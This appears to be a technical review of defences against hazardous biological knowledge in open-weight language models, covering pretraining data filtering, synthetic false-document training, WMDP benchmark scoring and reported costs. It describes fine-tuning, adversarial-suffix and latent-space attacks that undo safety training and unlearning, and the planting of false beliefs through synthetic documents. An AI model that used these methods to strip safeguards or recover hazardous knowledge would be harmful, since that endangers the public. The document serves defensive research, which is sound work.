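# Synthetic document training as a defence against hazardous knowledge in language models

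## What the defence is meant to do

Synthetic document training is a method of changing what a language model states as fact. A developer uses one model to write many documents that assert some proposition, then trains another model on them as if they were ordinary text. When developers use the method as a defence, the documents state falsehoods about a hazardous subject, such as making biological weapons, to make the trained model less useful to someone who wants to cause harm. An older and simpler defence, data filtering, removes text on the subject from the data before training. Both defences target hazardous knowledge, meaning facts or procedures that would help someone cause mass harm. They matter most to developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

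### How a model acquires knowledge

A language model uses billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, to compute how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the text so far. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to make the token that came next in the training text more probable. The model picks up facts this way, without anyone entering them, because they help with prediction, since weights that encode some chemistry give better guesses about how a chemistry article continues.

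Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining, the first and longest, uses a very large corpus of mostly web text. Annealing, which some developers call midtraining, is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining. It uses selected, higher-quality text, with a larger share of instructive and specialist material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of data filtering, used 500 billion tokens for pretraining and another 50 billion for annealing. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a much smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a predictor of web text into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some requests.

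*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews research indicating that most of what a model knows comes from pretraining, and that knowledge already in the weights is hard to remove or substantially change. A developer who wants a model without certain knowledge therefore has the best chance of getting one before fine-tuning starts. Annealing needs as much care as pretraining, because an annealing stage with a lot of scientific text can reintroduce knowledge that was filtered out of the web corpus.

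### What an open-weight release allows

A company that keeps its model's weights private and serves the model over the internet can screen requests and answers, close the accounts of abusive users and withdraw a faulty version. OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after outside evaluators found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast that episode with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025 and which had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI can stop distributing gpt-oss-120b, but it cannot reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Those people can also switch off any filter that came with the model, retrain the model and share the altered version without OpenAI's knowledge. Users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models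 to disable their safeguards.

How much this matters depends on how capable the released models are, and by late 2026 the best of them were close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight release's lag from the date a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a general capability index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. O'Brien and colleagues had put the usual lag at six to twelve months in 2025. The gap varies by subject. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer one for cybersecurity. In biology the gap was already small in August 2025, when gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's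 best closed model on a test of the practical know-how behind biological threats, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls stringent filtering one of the most promising safeguards for open-weight models. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) adds that developers have sometimes cited it to justify releasing a model. Whether that justification holds depends on how long the safeguard lasts once other people have the weights.

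### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

The common safeguards are applied after a model has learned hazardous knowledge. Refusal training fine-tunes the model on examples in which it declines harmful requests. Unlearning goes further and tries to make the model lose, or at least stop showing, particular knowledge. Either can make a model look safe in ordinary use, but a model that fails to produce a fact may still contain it.

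Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, gave an early account of why. They studied small models whose abilities they knew exactly, because they had either compiled the abilities into the weights or taught them with artificial grammars. In one experiment, they took a model that could count how often one letter occurs in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using data in which the two counts always differed by the same number, *q*. The model could get the right answer either by learning to count the new letter or by continuing to count the old one and adding *q*.

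In experiments by Jain and colleagues, fine-tuning mostly left the original ability in place and added a thin transformation on top, which they called a wrapper. Given an input *x*, the fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *f* is the original ability and *g* is the wrapper. Three results supported this interpretation. Deleting a few weights or neurons could bring the old behaviour back. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) could still recover the old answers. Further fine-tuning on a sample of the pretraining data revived the ability after a few steps, far faster than a model could have learned it from scratch.

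These were toy systems, and a check on language models trained on simple children's stories was only somewhat more realistic, but experience with large models fits the account. One team undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites this among several similar cases. Unlearning has been little harder to undo. O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning could consistently undo the existing tamper-resistant methods within several hundred steps, and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) still describes unlearning after pretraining as quickly reversible. A low score straight after unlearning is therefore weak evidence of lasting removal, since the knowledge may only be suppressed, as *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out.

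An attacker needs less material to recover suppressed knowledge than to teach a model something it never learned. If the knowledge is only suppressed, retraining just has to disrupt the suppression, and a handful of examples may be enough. Sometimes even harmless text is enough, so a user with no bad intent can remove a safeguard by accident. If the model never had the knowledge, retraining has to supply it, and the attacker must first find text that contains it.

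No one can yet tell from a model's weights whether a fact is absent. Researchers infer that it is absent when determined attempts to elicit it fail, so they rely heavily on attacks to judge these defences.

### Ignorance and false belief

Data filtering rests on the idea that a model cannot reveal what it never learned. In a post accompanying its study *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains and releases open models, argued that someone who asks for help with a bomb will get little from a model with no knowledge of bomb-making, even if the model doesn't refuse. The defence therefore doesn't depend on refusals, which an attacker could remove. Anthropic, a developer of closed models, has tested the same idea. For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch after removing text about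 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data.

The defence applies only to knowledge stored in the model's weights, not to documents that a user pastes into the prompt or a search tool retrieves. It also assumes that the model cannot work out the missing facts from the harmless text that remains. Casper and colleagues treat this assumption as an open question, because language models have shown a surprising ability to infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of it.

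Synthetic document training is based on the idea that giving a model a false belief might protect better than leaving it without the knowledge. (In this research, "belief" usually means what a model consistently treats as true.) A model that has absorbed a false account of a procedure may give a wrong answer where a model without the knowledge would guess, and an attacker who isn't an expert might not notice the error. The false account may also slow relearning, since an attacker's fine-tuning would have to displace it as well as install the true one. O'Brien and colleagues set out to test a similar hypothesis, that if removing unwanted knowledge makes a model harder to tamper with, teaching it incorrect information should make it harder still.

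Two results from 2025 gave some reason to expect the defence to work. Anthropic's alignment team published an encouraging proof of concept. Later that year, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that synthetic documents often, but not always, implant what the researchers judged to be genuine beliefs.

The wrapper account gives a possible reason to combine false documents with filtering instead of using them alone. In a model that has already learned the truth, a falsehood may only add another layer over that knowledge, and an attacker could remove this layer like any other. A filtered model should have little knowledge underneath to uncover. However, even false documents about a hazardous subject have to use its vocabulary and refer to its concepts, which are part of what the filter was meant to keep out. Experiments are needed to determine whether the benefit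 of the falsehoods outweighs the harm from this exposure.

### The attacker

The attacker in this setting has a copy of the weights and can do anything to them. The attacker lacks the hazardous knowledge; otherwise the model would be of little use to them. The defence does not assume that the attacker also lacks computing skill, and it would be unwise to do so. O'Brien and colleagues remark that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and expertise to run thousands. The longest attacks in their study took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which is well within the means of a small organisation or a determined individual.

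Data may be harder to come by. The study's attacks used 24,453 documents on proxy knowledge, which is publishable knowledge close to the hazardous kind that researchers measure instead so they can work openly. The makers of that collection reported spending over $200,000 on it and related datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues estimate from this that a good set of fine-tuning documents might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of expert labour, and perhaps more of both where the material is dangerous. They concede that no one knows much about how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

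The defence aims at tamper resistance, measured by how much someone must modify a model to restore the capability a safeguard removed. EleutherAI distinguishes this from robustness. It does not expect filtering to hold against an unlimited supply of good data, but hopes filtering will hold against people who have little of it. Casper and colleagues likewise think that anyone with enough data and training can undo any safeguard of this type, and that a developer can only try to make this laborious.

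Making hazardous knowledge harder to restore by retraining is useful if most would-be attackers lack data and expertise, but less useful against a well-funded group. OpenAI assumed a far stronger adversary when it prepared to release its gpt-oss models. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes training the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing, to make it as capable as possible at them. The defence may also stop working once one capable group retrains the model and posts the result, because everyone else can then download it.

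Four types of attack recur in tests of these defences:

- A few-shot attack puts worked question-and-answer examples in the prompt to draw out knowledge.
- An adversarial suffix attack adds a computer-optimised string to the prompt for the same purpose.
- A latent-space attack perturbs the model's internal activations and leaves its input and weights alone.
- A fine-tuning attack retrains the weights, either on text about the hazardous subject or on unrelated text.

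### The central study

*Deep Ignorance* is the fullest public test of the two defences together. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI and Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute led the work, with colleagues at both organisations and the University of Oxford. It appeared in August 2025 and was later published at ICLR 2026. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, which was expensive but necessary, because a model that has already trained on a text can't be used to test the effect of leaving it out. The models shared one architecture and the same total of 550 billion training tokens, so differences between them could be attributed to the data. O'Brien and colleagues asked whether filtering could keep out proxy knowledge about biological threats without harming other abilities, and whether filtered models would withstand tampering for longer than models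 with safeguards added after training. They also asked what other defences could add to filtering, and tested false documents by mixing them into the annealing stage. The models were small, handled only text and were not fine-tuned to follow instructions. Training stopped once the unfiltered model answered half the questions correctly on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of proxy knowledge with four options per question, on which guessing would score a quarter.

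## Measuring what the model knows

A developer should choose the test before building the defence, because in practice the test defines the knowledge that the defence has to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, O'Brien and colleagues took the keywords for their filter from a collection of research papers that included the sources of WMDP-Bio's questions. A low score on WMDP-Bio is therefore good evidence that the filter removed what the test covers, but weaker evidence that it removed other hazardous knowledge. Choosing early also keeps a developer from trying several measures and reporting the most flattering one. This is a real risk because different ways of scoring the same questions can rank two defences differently.

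### WMDP-Bio

WMDP-Bio is the 1,273-question biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues released the benchmark in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) because AI companies kept most of their own tests private, so outside researchers had no common way to measure hazardous knowledge or compare unlearning methods. The usual scoring method takes the letter from A to D to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the question and all the options, so random guessing would score 25%.

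Academics and consultants wrote questions about precursors to hazardous knowledge, its components and closely related topics, so that the test would cover only proxy knowledge. The topics include the history of biological weapons and the engineered viruses used to deliver genes in gene therapy. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and Li and colleagues removed any that contained sensitive information. They used the 122 biology questions they removed to check the proxy. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a proxy, though the check covered only two models and one unlearning method.

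A low score is more informative than a high one. A model that lacks the basic facts probably can't help much with a weapon, while a model that knows them may still be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, take the same view of biological benchmarks in general and liken many WMDP questions to a science quiz. WMDP leaves out laboratory skill, access to equipment, software tool use and multi-step tasks. A high score also doesn't show that a beginner would get further with the model than without it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, note that this had remained unclear even as models' scores on biology benchmarks rose.

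These omissions are serious when judging how dangerous a model is, but they matter less when judging a filter, whose immediate purpose is to keep facts out of the weights.

### Right answers without the knowledge

A model can score well above 25% on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology, because the options contain clues. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They also gave three larger open models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three were right on the same 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected if they had been guessing independently.

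The models might have seen the test during training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists this problem, called contamination, among the causes of inflated scores. Contamination is unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's result, since that model's training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

Shortcuts like these are a particular problem when testing a defence. Filtering biology out of the training data does not remove a model's general skill at multiple-choice tests, so a filtered model can score well above chance while knowing very little biology. Training that improves the model's guesses can also raise its score without teaching it any true facts. O'Brien and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the disappointing results of their false documents.

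### Two repairs

O'Brien and colleagues made two smaller tests from WMDP-Bio. For the robust subset, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. The format stays the same, so results are easy to compare with other work. Some clues in the options remain, because a question stayed in if even one of the three models missed it. Subtracting the 405 from each model's total gives option-only scores of about 34%, 29% and 27% on the remaining questions.

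The second repair is a cloze test, which scores each answer separately and never shows the model the options together. The model therefore can't compare their lengths or eliminate the odd one out. The tester places one answer after the question, records the probability the model gives to each token of that answer, and repeats this for the other three. Multiplying the probabilities (or adding their logarithms) would favour short answers, because every extra token brings in another number below one. The test therefore divides by length. For an answer *a* of *n* tokens to a question *q*, the score is

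score(*a*) = (1/*n*) × [log *p*(*a*₁ | *q*) + log *p*(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) + … + log *p*(*a*ₙ | *q*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁)]

and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

Suppose the question is "Why do bakers cut the top of a loaf before baking it?" The figures below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Answer | Tokens | Sum of log probabilities | Sum divided by length |
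|---|---|---|---|
| To control where the crust splits | 6 | −9.0 | −1.5 |
| To add salt | 3 | −6.6 | −2.2 |
| To cool the dough | 4 | −9.6 | −2.4 |
| To shrink the loaf | 4 | −10.4 | −2.6 |

Judged by the sums, the model appears to give the wrong answer, that bakers cut the loaf to add salt. It picks the right answer after the correction for length.

Some questions make no sense in this form, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 such questions and removed them, leaving 1,076.

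The cloze test is hard even for models that know the subject, because it depends on the exact wording of an answer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72.43% on the full test but 46.28% on the cloze version. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scores 52.79% and 36.34%. The second score is only 11 points above chance, so even a defence that brought the model down to chance would show a small effect. A filtered model that scores at chance on the cloze test could still have knowledge that another format would reveal.

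### Reading the gaps

O'Brien and colleagues compared the unfiltered model with two filtered ones. Their strong filter discarded every document containing at least two blocked terms. Their weak filter did the same in pretraining but sent flagged annealing documents to a second review, so it discarded about half as much annealing data.

| Questions | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
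|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| The 405 shortcut questions | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% |
| The 868 robust questions | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |

(The strong filter's two subset scores imply about 39.3% overall, so one of its published figures must be slightly off.)

The unfiltered model scores 30 points higher on the shortcut questions than on the robust ones. Its overall score of 52.79% is therefore an overestimate of its biology knowledge.

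Strong filtering lowers the score by 24 points on the shortcut questions and by 8.5 points on the robust ones. Removing biology papers should have made little difference to the shortcut questions if their clues were purely stylistic, such as length, so some of the clues probably depend on biology. A model that has read about a subject can sometimes pick out the only option that is a true statement without needing the question. The 405 discarded questions therefore measure both knowledge and test-taking, and the robust subset may understate how much knowledge the filter removed.

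The robust scores are still the safer basis for comparison. With 868 questions, sampling error is roughly three points either way, so the fall from 43.20% to 34.68% is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between the two filters is well within that error. The strong filter looks slightly better than the weak one on the full test, but only because of the shortcut questions. A developer who looked only at the total might discard twice as much annealing data for no benefit.

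Both filtered models remain nine or ten points above chance on the robust questions, about half the unfiltered model's margin. Clues left in the answer choices could account for much of this, since Llama 3.3 scores about 34% on the same questions when shown only the answer choices. The filtered models' cloze scores, which are close to chance, also support this explanation.

Some of the remainder could also be knowledge nobody needs to remove. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) examined 128 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them harmless, such as one about the command that changes a file's permissions. It put the realistic floor for scores on that part of the benchmark at about 30%. Nobody has published a similar count for biology.

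Another possibility is that the filter missed facts that were not in its source papers. This seems a smaller problem in biology than in cybersecurity. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning, reports that a keyword from the correct answer appears in the matching document collection for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. These figures are upper limits on the overlap in knowledge, because a shared word need not mean a shared fact. Only one of the five cybersecurity matches the researchers inspected was a real overlap.

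### Other causes of a low score

A filtered model might do badly because the filter also removed multiple-choice exercises, so the model had too little practice with the format. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two finished models, the unfiltered one and the weakly filtered one, on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that might teach relevant biology. On the robust subset, the unfiltered model gained 2.07 points and the filtered model 1.96. The gap between them stayed at nearly ten points, so lack of practice does not explain it. Both models probably already had enough practice, since the annealing data included 8.43 billion tokens of instruction-following exercises. The test did not include the strongly filtered model, and it can't show whether either model's correct answers come from knowledge or from clues.

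Trivial formatting errors can also lower scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing software that gave models an answer template with a placeholder, beginning with a dollar sign, for the letter they chose. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the software counted their otherwise clear choices as missing.

A low score can also mean that the defence damaged the model as a whole. *SHRED* makes this point about unlearning methods that appear to forget more deeply than others on WMDP. A developer therefore needs tests of what the model should have kept. O'Brien and colleagues used these:

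- MMLU-No-Bio consists of 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam that ranges from law to physics.
- MMLU-HSC-Bio covers high-school and college biology, the harmless knowledge closest to what the filter removes. It leaves out virology and medical genetics, which overlap too much with WMDP-Bio.
- PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.
- HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the plausible continuation of an everyday scene.
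- LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, which people can guess only after reading the whole of it.

A separate biology test is important because an average score can hide damage to one subject. When Li and colleagues applied their own unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, its WMDP-Bio score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But its score on MMLU's introductory virology questions dropped sharply. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their biology test, which avoided penalising the filter for removing knowledge it was meant to remove, but also made this kind of loss harder to see.

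### Tests for current models

WMDP-Bio no longer separates the most capable models. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports scores of 90.0% for Grok 4.6 and 90.9% for its predecessor. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols and often includes images, they scored 67.4% and 65.5% respectively. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks across dual-use biology benchmarks had stopped being informative, although a harder group still distinguished between models. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, analysed 29 models' answers to WMDP-Bio and found that a small share of the questions carried most of the information about how the models differed.

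Evaluators of frontier models now use harder tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers five knowledge tests, including VCT and a revised version that is more resistant to shortcuts. The model scored about 61% on both, against an expert baseline of 21.6% on the original. SecureBio also had the model complete long agentic tasks, such as reproducing published biological AI tools. It measured refusals separately and excluded refused questions from the knowledge scores, so that refusals would not be mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

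Unlearning research has been slower to change. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still tests Zephyr-7B on WMDP and MMLU, much as Li and colleagues did in 2024. RWKU, a benchmark that *SHRED* also uses, has a more thorough design. It combines fill-in-the-blank questions, paraphrases, nine kinds of adversarial prompt and checks on neighbouring facts that the model should keep. However, it tests knowledge of 200 famous people, so it can't replace a test of hazardous biology.

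WMDP-Bio is more useful for testing a filter than its saturation suggests. Small models trained from scratch score in the middle of its range, so a change in either direction is visible. On a test as hard as VCT, they might score near the bottom with or without filtering. Even a frontier model that scores 90% on WMDP-Bio has plenty of room to fall, and if a filtered version still scored 80% on the robust questions, that would be clear evidence that the filter had failed. A low score would be weaker evidence that the filter had worked, because a capable model might be able to work out on a harder test what it could not recall on WMDP-Bio. A developer filtering a frontier model would therefore need to run both WMDP-Bio and a harder test.

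## Filtering hazardous text out of the training data

A filter for a modern training corpus must use little compute per document, because it has to check hundreds of millions of them. It must also recognise its subject in many forms, from journal articles to forum posts. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, combined a keyword list, which takes almost no compute to check, with a small classifier that runs only on documents containing those keywords.

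### Labelled papers and a blocklist

To build the filter, O'Brien and colleagues needed examples of the text to remove. They used two sets of biomedical papers that the makers of the WMDP benchmark had assembled, 24,453 containing proxy knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, read 15,231 of the proxy papers and list scientific terms unlikely to appear in ordinary text. They then used Llama to review each term and keep it only if it seemed relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers also dropped terms common throughout biology, keeping only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in the proxy papers.

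This left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Many name particular viruses, cell lines or laboratory products, but some are broad words, such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". Broad words can appear in almost any kind of text, so the filter acts only on documents with at least two listed terms. About 91.6% of the 410 million pretraining documents fell below this threshold and needed no further filtering.

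### Precision and recall

A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents that it catches. If recall is low, hazardous knowledge stays in the corpus. Precision is the share of the caught documents that are hazardous, so a filter with low precision throws away harmless text.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on about 30,000 labelled documents, roughly a third of which contained proxy knowledge. Its recall was 98.21% and its precision 44.02%. For every 100 proxy documents in the test, the blocklist caught 98 and also flagged about 125 harmless ones.

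Neither the precision nor the recall applies directly to the web. The test combined scientific papers, and rewritten versions of them, with web pages that Llama had labelled. The researchers chose those pages from ones the blocklist had flagged, so every harmless page among them counted as a mistake and lowered the precision. Without the web pages, precision was 58.28%. The recall figure is biased upward because the test left out web pages on the subject that the blocklist had missed.

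Llama's labels give a rough estimate of the blocklist's precision on ordinary web text. Llama labelled about 75,000 flagged pages and put only about 11% in the proxy category, even though it was instructed to include borderline cases. If those pages were typical, roughly nine in ten web pages the blocklist flags are harmless.

### The classifier and its threshold

The second stage of the pipeline can return some of those harmless documents to the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small model for analysing text, to estimate the probability that a document contains proxy knowledge. Nearly all their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on papers might not detect the same facts in a lecture or a news story, so they had a language model rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams. They also added the web pages that Llama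 had labelled. Papers on subjects such as law and physics served as examples of text to keep. The training set contained 198,184 documents.

ModernBERT can read 8,192 tokens at once, so the pipeline splits longer documents into chunks and removes a document if any chunk scores above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, so the pipeline removed a document if the classifier gave any chunk more than about a 1% probability of containing proxy knowledge. This removed about 5% of the annealing documents. They also trained a model on data filtered at a threshold of 0.5, which removed only 2.02% of annealing documents and 0.94% of pretraining documents, but they left that model out of their comparison of filters. Its scores would have helped to show how much harmless text a developer needs to remove.

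Because the threshold was low, the classifier failed to correct many of the blocklist's mistakes. The pipeline still removed a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting C# code from reverse engineering. Most of what it removed from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, was probably harmless. Translation exercises caused further errors, perhaps because the classifier was trained only on English.

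### Strong and weak filters

The strong and weak filters differ only in annealing. In pretraining, both discard the same 8.42% of documents, about 34.5 million. In annealing, the strong filter discards 9.36% and the weak filter, which uses the classifier to check documents flagged by the blocklist, discards 4.96%. The weak filter replaces them with flagged documents that the classifier approved, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. All the filtered models trained for slightly more than one pass through their data to make up for the missing documents.

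O'Brien and colleagues also trained models using the classifier to filter pretraining data. The table gives percentage scores before any attack. Random guessing would score 25% on the two proxy knowledge tests. The general average covers MMLU, PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Robust questions | Cloze test | MMLU | LAMBADA | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
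| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 47.08 | 56.05 |
| Blocklist (strong filter) | Blocklist | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 47.29 | 55.53 |
| Blocklist (weak filter) | Blocklist and classifier | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 54.05 | 57.88 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 51.81 | 57.37 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 48.86 | 56.22 |

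(The robust scores differ by less than a point from those in the previous section, which come from another part of the same paper.)

Every filter brought the cloze score to within two points of chance and lowered the robust score by six to nine points. Each row describes a single trained model, and the filters' scores differ too little to show which removes the most.

The weak filter's high general average comes almost entirely from a seven-point gain on LAMBADA. That gain may mean little, since O'Brien and colleagues elsewhere report the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 51.87% instead of 47.08%. On the other three tests, the unfiltered model averages 59.0%, the weak filter 59.2% and the strong filter 58.3%. The weak filter therefore seems to do no detectable harm on these tests, and the strong filter seems to lower the average by less than a point.

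O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing about a tenth of a model's training documents had so little effect, and concluded that developers should usually worry more about removing too little than too much. The result supports this view for general ability, but less strongly for biology and medicine, where most of the losses would occur. The researchers also acknowledge that the filters may have changed the models in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

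Filtering requires training a model from scratch, so it is worth doing only if its effects withstand more retraining than those of methods applied to a finished model. Low scores before an attack are not enough to justify it, because methods that need less compute can produce them too. O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal activations become scrambled when it processes text on a harmful subject. Before any attack, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the robust questions and slightly worse on the cloze test, with similarly small effects on general ability.

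### The cost of filtering

O'Brien and colleagues estimated the computation for one training run as

*C* = 8.32 × *P* × *D* = 8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.50 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. (The usual rule of thumb has 6 in place of 8.32. Their runs needed more mainly because they saved memory by repeating some calculations.) Building the filter and running both stages over the whole corpus took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the training total. About half of that went on rewriting papers to give the classifier more varied examples. The weak filter cost only 0.61%, because it doesn't use the classifier in pretraining.

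Filtering took a larger share of the machine time. The full run lasted about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 needed to train one model. The share is probably this high because the H100s were often idle while CPUs searched for keywords. However, a developer can train several models on the same filtered corpus. The amount of filtering work also depends on the size of the corpus, not the model, so its share should fall as models grow.

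Testing whether a filter works costs a lot because every change to the filter requires training another model from scratch. The contract for all the study's pretraining runs was $476,000. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments of this type as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues tested filtering at Anthropic, using a classifier to choose which text about weapons to remove. They reported a 33% reduction in accuracy relative to chance on a test of harmful capabilities. The absolute change was small, from 33.7% to 30.8%. If chance was 25%, filtering removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose held steady.

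By the same calculation, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* reduced the unfiltered model's margin over chance by about half on the robust questions and by 84% on the cloze test. The tests, subjects and models all differed between the two experiments, so this doesn't show that the weak filter was better than Anthropic's. Anthropic's unfiltered model also had little measurable knowledge to remove. Both experiments reduced the target knowledge without an obvious loss elsewhere.

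### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents discards harmless text when only one sentence in a document is hazardous, and it leaves hazardous sentences in documents that pass the filter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

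Rathi and Radford tried two versions of token filtering. In loss masking, the model reads medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. They trained 521-million-parameter models at a range of thresholds and found that token filtering could reduce ability in medicine as much as document filtering did, with less damage to ability in biology.

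The advantage of removing tokens over filtering whole documents grew with model size. Rathi and Radford compared the computation used to train a filtered model with the smaller amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, the filtered model's training took about 30 times as much computation with document filtering and over 7,000 times as much with token removal. Differences on exams were smaller, because both methods brought models to around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The token-filtered models were somewhat weaker on one of these exams and on the medical parts of MMLU, and they gave far fewer correct answers to open-ended health questions. Their biology scores fell slightly, but their scores in other subjects did not change.

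Glarou and Jaggi later compared the approaches in their own models. They also tested suppression during pretraining, which adds a training step on removed medical documents after every 50 ordinary steps. The added step reverses the usual update, making the text less probable. The table shows how much worse their one-billion-parameter models were than an unfiltered model at predicting correct answers, before any attack. Higher numbers mean a greater loss of ability.

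| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Token filtering more than doubled the loss in both medicine and biology, and the ratio between them stayed close to three to one. Glarou and Jaggi's result suggests that token filtering won't always spare a neighbouring subject, but they tested only one setting of each filter at this size, so their result doesn't refute Rathi and Radford's. Suppression had a better ratio, about seven to one.

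Token filtering needs a label for every token, which is hard to obtain by hand. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into more interpretable features, to find tokens that strongly activated at least two medical features. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then used these labels to train a small classifier that could process the full corpus with little compute. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.894. A classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the model that O'Brien and colleagues used, scored 0.812 on the same task. The largest single improvement came from using a pair of models, one reading the text left to right and the other right to left.

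Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text, as O'Brien and colleagues did. This also removes more harmless text, which weakens the model's other abilities, though larger models can learn more from what remains.

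The choice of filtering method also affects later safety training. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, which would be a serious drawback for a developer who also planned to use refusal training.

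### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

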